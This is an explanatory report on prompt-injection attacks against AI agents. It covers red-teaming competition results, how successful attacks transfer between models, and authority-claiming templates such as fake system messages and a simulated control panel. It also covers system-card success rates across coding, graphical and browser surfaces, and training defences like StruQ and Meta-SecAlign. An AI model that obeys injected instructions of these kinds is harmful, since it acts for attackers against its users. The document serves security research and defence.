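Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If the 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly (about 324 per scenario) and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but Opus was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, so an attacker would gain more from choosing a vulnerable scenario than from making more attempts on a resistant one.

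Tool-use scenarios had the highest success rate, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Gemini and Opus were exceptions. Gemini's computer-use rate was 16.2%, and Opus's was 1.1%, nearly double its tool-use rate. The researchers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, while the others relied partly on simulated material. They suggest that the real transcripts looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the tool-use figures could overstate the risk in a real mailbox, although developers may also have worked harder on securing their coding agents.

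### How far the rates apply outside the competition

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do. Their attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that an outsider planting text on a web page usually would not have. The researchers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models. A typical attempt on a real product would therefore probably succeed less often.

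For a determined attacker with time and feedback, the 13 scenarios out of 37 are a better guide to Opus's weakness than the 0.5% rate. That rate counts failed drafts, which such an attacker would discard before sending the best one. The competition also allowed only one turn, and the researchers mention that attacks that escalate over several steps have had some success elsewhere.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the success rates largely reflect the skill and habits of a few dozen people. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace with no plateau, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more of them. Against several models, however, successes began to accumulate faster at a point when the researchers think participants had found a method that worked and started reusing it. A steady count of successes could therefore come from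 a limited number of distinct weaknesses.

Dziemian also warns that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a 0.5% attack success rate is a serious exposure. But multiplying that rate by the number of inputs assumes that skilled attackers wrote all of them, and most email is invoices and newsletters.

By default, the researchers disabled reasoning before the answer. In a later comparison on a fixed set of attacks, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2, an open-weight model, with reasoning and 35% without it. This result from one model suggests that the competition rates might be somewhat high for agents that reason. The companies have since released successors to the leading models, and the 2025 rates don't apply to them.

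### Attacks that worked on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pair of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. For most models, these rates are far higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model.

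How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 fell in between, succeeding 1% to 5% of the time on Opus and more than 10% of the time on every other model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises this asymmetry. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to practise on the most attack-resistant one available.

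Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, but differences in scenario difficulty could also explain some of the pattern. All 44 successful attacks on Opus come from the 13 scenarios in which it failed, which are presumably among the easier ones for an attacker. Successful attacks on Gemini come from all 37 scenarios, including those where Opus never failed. The transfer figures therefore reflect both the quality of the attack and the difficulty of the scenario. Comparing attacks that succeeded on different models within the same scenario would separate the two, although 44 attacks is a small sample for this.

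Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Each attack in the competition got only one try per model, so some recorded successes were lucky, and some failures would presumably have worked on another try.

### Templates that claimed authority

The researchers used language models to label the attempts by strategy, with 27 strategies in total and about four per attempt. Forged reasoning, the technique that Ye and colleagues studied, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Text disguised as a system message, the plainest form of system override, appeared in 81,879 attempts and succeeded 3.6% of the time, barely above the average. Emotional appeals had the lowest success rate, at 1.6%. The ranking is only suggestive, because attempts combined several strategies and some participants used the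 same method repeatedly.

The attacks that worked most widely used more elaborate claims of authority. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that each succeeded in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. Its template described the interaction as a simulation and included a fake control panel, so that the injected orders looked like privileged settings. Three of the other templates also presented their orders as outranking the model's normal rules. One imitated a formal protocol, another a list of high-priority rules, and the third a set of modes for interpreting the model's rules.

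In the announcement, Dziemian calls the simulation template a universal attack and a structural weakness in how models process instructions. It worked on nine of the 13 models, which is impressive but not universal. The result shows that a forged system can still work when a bare order to ignore earlier instructions does not. But a single participant wrote all 63 texts, and the grouping included only successes, so we can't tell how reliable the template was without knowing how many times it failed.

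### Whether more capable models resist better

Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but with so few models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the result doesn't establish whether capability helps.

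Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training recipe matters more than raw capability. These numbers fit that conclusion, but the competition did not test it by varying any model's training.

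Of the 2,679 saved attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor. The set included 344 attacks chosen because they had already worked on the predecessor, but they explain only part of the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against the older model.

Training a model to resist injection did not guarantee a good result either. SecAlign 70B is an open-weight model trained specifically for that purpose, and the set includes 217 attacks against it out of a possible 261.

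### The benchmark of 1,130 attacks

Developers of later models needed a fixed benchmark they could run without hiring hundreds of attackers. Anthropic introduced one, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June. The attacks come from a later round of the competition than the one in the March paper, which the card cites as the benchmark's source. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the 28 scenarios as new and dates the benchmark to the first quarter of 2026. The models in the source competition included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which was among the original 13. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the arena up to August.

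Red-teamers attacked a group of models, and the organisers removed duplicate attacks and kept those that transferred well between models. Each scenario has about 40 attacks on average. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker finds one that works within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

The attacks in this benchmark were selected because they transfer between models, so on average they are much stronger than a typical competition entry. Scores on the benchmark therefore cannot be compared with the 0.5% or the 8.5%. The selection also puts models from the source competition at a disadvantage, because the attacks were chosen partly for having worked on those models. For this reason, Anthropic warns that the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable with those of models that the red-teamers never attacked.

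For a newer model, the bias is in the opposite direction and makes the model look more robust than it is. Selection discards attacks that exploit a quirk of one model, and nobody has searched for the newer model's own quirks. The March results suggest how large this effect could be. Opus 4.5 fell for only 2.5% of the saved attacks, most of which participants had found on weaker models, but people attacking it directly had broken it in a third of the scenarios. Choosing attacks that transfer should reduce the bias, since attacks on robust models transfer best, but the set would still lack attacks written for the newer model.

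According to Dziemian, laboratories receive the competition attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones to train defences, while Gray Swan holds some data back to keep the benchmark useful. Held-out attacks can still resemble the ones a laboratory trained on, particularly when a few dozen people write most of the attacks. Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security. A single attack from the benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, but when Anthropic published the model's card, it was still setting up the bug bounty in which people would attack the model directly.

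## Success rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major Claude model. The cards from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) onwards break attack success rates down by how many attempts the attacker gets, whether safeguards are on, and which surface the attacker targets (the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a code repository or a web browser). The success rate varies widely with these conditions, from 0% to 85.7% in the card for Opus 4.6.

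### Repeated attempts against Opus 4.5

Gray Swan, which hosted the public competition, also built an older benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) from attacks that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single ART attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates of up to 92%.

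If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%.

The prediction for ten attempts is close to the published figure, but the one for a hundred is 36 points too high. Attackers failed to break more than a third of the scenarios in a hundred attempts, whereas they would have failed in fewer than one in a hundred if every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others. If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, and the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but if this is roughly right, an attacker who has failed a hundred times in one scenario would have a better chance in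 a different one.

The 63% probably overstates the danger from web pages and emails. The Opus 4.5 card has two ART charts, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks, including forged reasoning and attempts to override the system prompt. Anthropic notes that all success rates rose when it added these attacks. In the next card, after correcting some grading errors in the benchmark, Anthropic reports a 16.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 after a hundred indirect attempts. The corrections alone are unlikely to have lowered the rate that much, so The Decoder's figures almost certainly come from the combined chart, and 16.5% is the more relevant number for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

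### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer benchmark

By May 2026, ART could no longer tell the best models apart. After a hundred attempts, attackers succeeded 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7, 9.6% against Opus 4.8 and 15.9% against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote that its attacks and scenarios had become too simple for current systems. From Sonnet 5 in June, Anthropic used a new benchmark instead, the Gray Swan set of 1,130 transferable attacks. The Opus 5 card gives the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within 15 attempts:

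| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol. The published rates after fifteen attempts were 2.0% and 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to work than fifteen on Opus 5. Both fifteen-attempt rates are again lower than independent attempts would have produced, which is 3.0% for Opus 5 and 38% for Sol. Rounding explains part of the difference for Opus 5, because a single-attempt rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would give anything from 2.2% to 3.7% after fifteen attempts.

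Anthropic reports only averages over the benchmark's 28 scenarios, and successful attacks in just a few scenarios could produce them. Sol's average would result if about 14% of attacks worked in six scenarios and none worked in the other 22. Opus 5's would result if 5.6% of attacks worked in one scenario and none worked in the rest.

Very few attacks succeeded against the best models. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, about two worked on Opus 5 and five or six on Opus 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 35 would have worked on Sol, far too many for chance to explain the gap.

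It is harder to judge whether that gap is fair to OpenAI. Anthropic ran Claude without safeguards but tested other developers' models through the public endpoints that paying customers use. Those may include extra protection, so this difference can only have helped the other developers. On the other hand, a developer that trains more on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions will do better on a test from the same source. The ranking of models also depends on the attacks used. Luna did slightly better than Sol against GPT-Red's indirect injections, but in this test attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol.

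### Opus 4.6 in code and on a screen

Anthropic uses Shade, an automated adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, to test models on coding and on operating a computer through its graphical interface. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human experts, and gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

In February 2026, none of Shade's attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding environments succeeded, even with safeguards off. In a graphical interface, 17.8% of its attempts succeeded, and after 200 attempts it had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios. Safeguards lowered those figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. All four percentages come from tests with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

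Most of the difference between the code and graphical-interface results came from using different attackers, though VentureBeat attributed it to moving "that same attack" from one to the other. Anthropic and Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for the graphical test because the previous one had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The old attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, 0.29% of its attempts worked, and it succeeded within 200 attempts in 7.14% of scenarios. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the new attacker was optimised against Claude and worked in simplified scenarios where the model could always find the injection.

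In May, Anthropic also upgraded the attacker used in its coding tests. Shade could not find successful attacks on the latest models, so Anthropic had Gray Swan train a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Attacks on Opus 4.8 then succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts and 7.14% of graphical attempts, and in 57.5% of coding scenarios and 50.0% of graphical scenarios. The large gap between the two surfaces disappeared when both were tested with a strong attacker.

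Some models still seem more vulnerable when using graphical interfaces. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.31% of coding attempts and 2.25% of graphical ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, was also tested on a Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Graphical interfaces may be harder to secure, though by much less than February's figures suggest.

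The units in these tables are easy to confuse. The graphical test has only 14 scenarios, so 78.6% is 11 of them and 57.1% is eight. The 17.8% under "1 attempt" is presumably the share of all attempts that succeeded, rather than the chance that an attacker's first attempt succeeds, because Anthropic described Opus 4.8's "1 attempt" figures that way when it republished them in July. An attacker that improves as it goes could do worse than average on its first attempt.

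Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded at nearly the same rate in coding (0.56%) and in the graphical test (0.54%), but they broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only one of 14 graphical ones. If the 0.54% rate had applied equally to every graphical scenario, 200 independent attempts on each would have broken about nine of the 14. Instead, all of the roughly 15 graphical successes came from one scenario. A developer might be able to fix that scenario individually, while the coding failures were spread across 13.

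### Browser results with and without safeguards

A browser agent reads pages that anyone can write. To test one, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack systems, and selected 129 web environments containing their injections. Each scenario allows ten attempts, and a program checks whether the attack worked. With extended thinking on, the results were:

| Model | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 129 |
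|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | None | 31.5% | 81 |
| Opus 4.8 | Those deployed in May | 0.5% | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | None | 29.7% | 71 |
| Mythos 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.70% | 11 |
| Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | None | 0.93% | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 |

Anthropic's basic safeguard is a set of probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. They check tool results before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run.

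The safeguards changed between Opus 4.8's 0.5% and Opus 5's zero, so the difference can't be credited to the new model. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 again with auto mode, only one of about 1,290 attempts succeeded. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was nearly as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8, but with auto mode no attempts against it succeeded. The zeros are therefore mainly evidence about auto mode. The model itself also improved. Without safeguards, the success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, although Sonnet 5, released a few weeks before Opus 5, did better still.

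Anthropic ran this test in its product Claude Cowork, which always runs at least the probes, so Cowork's users never face the 3.70% success rate. A developer who builds an agent on the model without added safeguards could face it.

Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently, since one examines input and the other output. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. But an injection that looks like ordinary work might get past both at once. The request in the Cline issue title to install a helper package might have done so. Anthropic's results don't separate the two layers, so they can't show how independent the failures are.

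Probes alone helped much less on other surfaces. In coding, they reduced successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and broken scenarios from 13 to four. In the graphical test, they roughly halved the successful attempts, but the one weak scenario was still broken. For Opus 4.8, the success rate in that test dropped only from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight, which Anthropic attributes to one scenario where a single attempt out of 200 happened to succeed.

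### What no successes in 129 scenarios can rule out

The calculation for the 6,000 emails to Fiu also works here. Suppose that an attacker with ten attempts could break a share p of all scenarios like these, and that the 129 are an independent sample of them. At 95% confidence, the largest p compatible with a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)^129 = 0.05,

which gives p of about 2.3%. A quick approximation for any test with no successes is 3 divided by the number of trials.

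It is safer to count each scenario as one trial, which gives a limit of 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts as trials would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but ten attempts at the same scenario are far from independent. When Opus 5 ran without safeguards, the 3.70% of attempts that succeeded all came from 11 scenarios, in which about 43% of attempts worked.

Even that accounts only for sampling error. The red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that such attacks may miss vulnerabilities specific to later models. Auto mode could also have weaknesses that only direct attacks on it would reveal.

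The graphical test shows that the calculated upper limit may not hold when the attacker changes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The card's percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 scenarios. Zero successes in 14 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. Three months later, the stronger attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios against the same model.

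### The series since November 2025

Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then, after the slash, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The Gray Swan column instead gives the chance of success within the stated number of attempts. The coding and graphical rates were measured without safeguards. All rates for Opus 4.6 and later are with extended thinking, except Opus 4.6's browser rate with safeguards. The Opus 4.7 rates come from the Opus 4.8 card.

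| Model | Gray Swan attacks | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | ART, 100 attempts: 16.5% | 0.3% / 10.0% | 0% / 0% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 21.7% | 0% / 0% | NEW ATTACKER: 17.8% / 78.6% | NEW TEST: 0.29% / 2.06% | 0.08% / 0.77% |
| Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | NEW ATTACKER: 2.34% / 60.0% | 0.46% / 7.1% | NEW TEST: 40.0% / 78.3% | 4.2% / 12.4% |
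| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 9.6% | 7.03% / 57.5% | 7.14% / 50.0% | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | NEW BENCHMARK, 15 attempts: 2.0% | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.54% / 7.1% | 3.70% / 8.5% | AUTO MODE: 0% / 0% |

The browser figures for Opus 4.5 come from a chart Anthropic published at the model's launch, for tests in which an attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The old safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

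Rates on either side of a capitalised label are not comparable. Opus 4.8 had reached nearly zero on the February browser test, so Anthropic commissioned a harder one. The hundredfold rise in the browser column between February and May therefore does not mean that Claude became easier to hijack. Rates also rose from at or near zero when Anthropic used a stronger attacker in the graphical test after Opus 4.5 and in the coding test after Opus 4.6.

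Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and most of them show large improvements. On the February browser test, attacks succeeded in 6.40% of attempts against Opus 4.5 and 0.29% against Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, successful attempts fell roughly tenfold in coding, graphical interface use and browser use.

These comparisons somewhat favour the newer model, since attackers develop their methods on older ones. Even Shade, which Anthropic classes as an adaptive attacker, had optimised its coding attacks on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it to test Opus 5. A live bug bounty avoids this problem. In May, Anthropic and Gray Swan gave expert red-teamers a week to attack Opus 4.8 and other models directly, with the models' identities hidden, in 12 scenarios across tool use, coding and the browser. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 and ahead of comparable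 models from other developers. Its rank among the Claude models roughly matched the automated test results.

Some newer models were less resistant than their predecessors. Opus 4.8 did clearly worse than Opus 4.7 in the graphical test, where attacks succeeded in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 4.7. In coding with safeguards on, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic defends the coding result as a better balance between robustness and false alarms over harmless content. That may be a good trade for users, but the card's section on prompt injection gives no figures for false alarms, so readers can't tell how much more useful the model became. In the browser, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% against the earlier Mythos Preview.

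Extended thinking can change attack success rates as much as a new model does, in either direction. Turning it off raised Opus 4.8's rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in browser use. On ART, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded more often with extended thinking (21.7% after a hundred attempts) than without it (14.8%). Anthropic could not find out why, because Gray Swan does not share the benchmark's scenarios or the model's responses. Withholding them also makes ART harder to train for than a test the developer runs in-house.

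In its system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so its resistance to injected instructions did not come with stricter refusals. Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Help Net Security reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in adaptive tests of coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

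### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

Almost all of these rates come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Outsiders contributed attacks and did some of the testing, but Anthropic decided which tests to report and when to replace them. Even so, its rivals publish less information that readers can check.

After the Opus 4.8 card came out, VentureBeat compared the four companies' disclosures. Anthropic had published injection results for four surfaces, with rates for repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had published one score, for known attacks on connectors. With GPT-5.6, it added the harder search and function-calling test and the trials against GPT-Red. For those, it reported the share of attempts that succeeded, so readers can't tell how many scenarios a persistent attacker would eventually break.

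Meta's entry in the comparison covered its open-weight Llama models and the security tools released with them. Its injection benchmark was AgentDojo, a public test bed in which an agent does 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while its tools return injected text. Anthropic measured the 16.5% for Muse Spark, Meta's newer model.

Google had published no injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in Anthropic's chart for the new Gray Swan benchmark, but it has no directly comparable score because it was a target in the competition the benchmark is based on.

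## Training on a fixed set of attacks

AI companies publish little about how they train their models to resist injection, but researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta have released their methods, their code and some of their trained models, which anyone can attack. Their best-known methods train a model on simulated injections built from a few templates chosen in advance. The trained models resisted nearly all the hand-written attacks on the usual test lists, but when other researchers adjusted their attacks to the models' responses, nearly all of them worked.

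### The idea from image recognition

Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and a simple attack cut that to 6.4%. They wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a formula:

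min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture and y is its correct label. θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than a fixed amount. E is the average over the pictures the classifier will receive. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and the outer minimum means choosing the parameters that make the average of that loss as small as possible.

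In practice, the training software alternates between attacking the network and adjusting it. For each batch of pictures, it calculates which pixel changes would raise the current network's loss, makes a small change in that direction, trims anything that falls outside S, and repeats the process several times. Then it adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. Because this changes the network, the next batch needs new attacks.

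If the loss under this objective is close to zero, the network resists every change in S, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This protection does not extend to changes outside S, and the digit network's accuracy dropped sharply once the changes grew slightly larger than those used in training. The software also finds only an approximate maximum, and the loss rarely gets close to zero. Against the strongest attack the researchers tried, the trained digit network labelled 89% of images correctly, but a network for small colour photographs labelled only 46% correctly. On unaltered photographs, that second network was 87% accurate, compared with 95% for the same design trained normally.

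The result depends on how strong the inner attack is. When Mądry and colleagues used a single large change instead of repeated small ones, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures this produced but had no resistance to the repeated attack. Attacks prepared before training are an even weaker substitute, because they are not adjusted to the network. Training on them leaves out the search for the worst case, which is the inner maximum in the formula. It is therefore ordinary training on extra examples, and a low loss shows only that the network handles those examples.

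The inner search is much harder for language models. Nobody can define S neatly for prompt injection, since an attacker who controls a web page can write anything on it. Text also changes in whole tokens, so the software cannot adjust a word slightly as it would a pixel. The best-known gradient-based method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the injection and keeps swapping them for others that make the attacker's desired answer more probable. A single example can take about 256,000 trials. Repeating that throughout training would take an enormous amount of compute, whereas pasting in a template takes almost none.

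### StruQ and the separate channel for data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterised query that protects databases. The application supplies its prompt and the untrusted data separately, and a small program joins them, marking the start of each part with reserved tokens. The program first deletes anything in the data that spells out one of these tokens, so ordinary text cannot produce them. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forged token can join the halves of another.

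The delimiters stop an attacker from forging the boundary between instructions and data, but a model still has to be trained to ignore instructions in the data. The researchers started with Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, models that could only continue text, because the usual instruction training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. They took a standard collection of instructions, data and answers, and left half of it unchanged to preserve the model's usefulness. In a quarter of the examples, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the original task were already finished. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction. They did not alter examples without any data.

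The added instructions were harmless and came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so a model couldn't tell them apart by their content and had to rely on where they appeared. To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues reproduced BIPIA, a similar defence trained on injections that people had written to be malicious. Three kinds of hand-written attack succeeded against it at most 7% of the time on BIPIA's own test set, but up to 54% on Chen and colleagues' test set. They suspect that BIPIA's model had partly learned to ignore a certain kind of instruction, wherever it appeared.

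To test StruQ, the researchers used 208 tasks in which the attacker wanted the model to print a particular word. These are some of the success rates:

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer with genuine delimiters, then an instruction | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
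| Injections that a language model revises after each try | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The defence reduced utility only slightly. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's about as often with the defence as without it, and Mistral's rate fell by about one percentage point.

The attacks in the last two rows both adapt to the model, and GCG still worked more than half the time. Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was not fully secure, and that it differed from traditional adversarial training because it involved no search for the worst case. They also noticed that 68% of the injections a language model wrote against StruQ were closely related to the task. The training injections came from randomly chosen examples and were seldom related to the task, so the model was trained on few injections that seemed to belong there.

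### From SecAlign to Meta-SecAlign

StruQ trains a model only on the right answer. *SecAlign* (2024), a successor from some of the same researchers, kept the separate channel and added the wrong answer to the training, to push the model away from it. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

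SecAlign's low attack success rate did not carry over to newer Llama models. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking defences of this kind, puts the original rate under GCG at close to 0%. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) later measured rates of 28.8% for a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 53.8% for one with 70 billion.

SecAlign also cut the larger model's utility on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, from 59.8% to 6.2%. The model's 0% attack success rate there is therefore little evidence that it can resist attacks while doing useful work.

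Chen and colleagues traced much of the damage to SecAlign's practice of always placing injections at the end of the data, which taught the model to ignore the last instruction in the input. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system prompt. When a user asked one model trained this way to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty response.

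Meta-SecAlign placed about half of its simulated injections at the start of the data, and this change alone raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%. It also replaced answers written by an older model with answers that the model under training wrote before training began. The two answers in each training pair then differed mainly in which instruction they followed, and training did not push the model towards another model's style.

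### One training example and the loss

Suppose a developer's prompt asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data is the word "omelette". The training software picks another example from the collection, a question about the origins of yoga, and adds it to the data. The result is the injected input x.

The wanted answer W is the original model's response to the clean input, an omelette recipe. The unwanted answer U is its response to the yoga question alone. The original model can write both answers even if it has no resistance to injection, because it never sees the two requests together. Training then minimises

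loss = −log σ( β log [π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)] − β log [π(U | x) / π₀(U | x)] ).

π(W | x) is the probability that the model under training gives to the recipe when it reads the injected input. π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. Each fraction therefore measures how far training has moved the model towards an answer or away from it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to these movements.

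Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the recipe is 20 times as probable as before and the essay on yoga is a thousand times less probable. The expression in the outer brackets is then 0.1 × (3.0 + 6.9), or about 0.99, and the loss falls to about 0.32. As the gap between the two logarithms widens, the loss approaches zero and the example has less influence on the model.

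Comparing the model with its original version keeps it from drifting and losing its other abilities. The original, however, obeys injections. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later changed both this comparison and the training data.

The injected input x is fixed before training starts. The minimum in the formula means that training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, but training does not include a search for a version of the yoga question that the model is less likely to ignore. The researchers trained on 19,157 examples three times, which took seven hours on eight processors for the larger model. *SecAlign* had already suggested a more computationally demanding alternative, optimising the injections against the model at every training step, and had cautioned that the method was not a standalone solution.

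Training on a fixed set of attacks worked well against static attacks. On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 14.7% to 1.9%. On InjecAgent, another test of agents that use tools, it reduced the rate from 53.8% to 0.5%. The model's utility fell by no more than 2.7 percentage points on any of eight benchmarks.

The model had also learned more than a list of templates. Its resistance carried over to agents, even though none of the training examples involved tools. In another test, models had to paraphrase commands without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original Llama, so it had become better at treating a command as text.

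GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the larger model. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker using GCG unrealistically strong, because GCG needs access to the model's weights. But they have published the weights, so anyone can get that access. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they write that prompt injection "is not solved".

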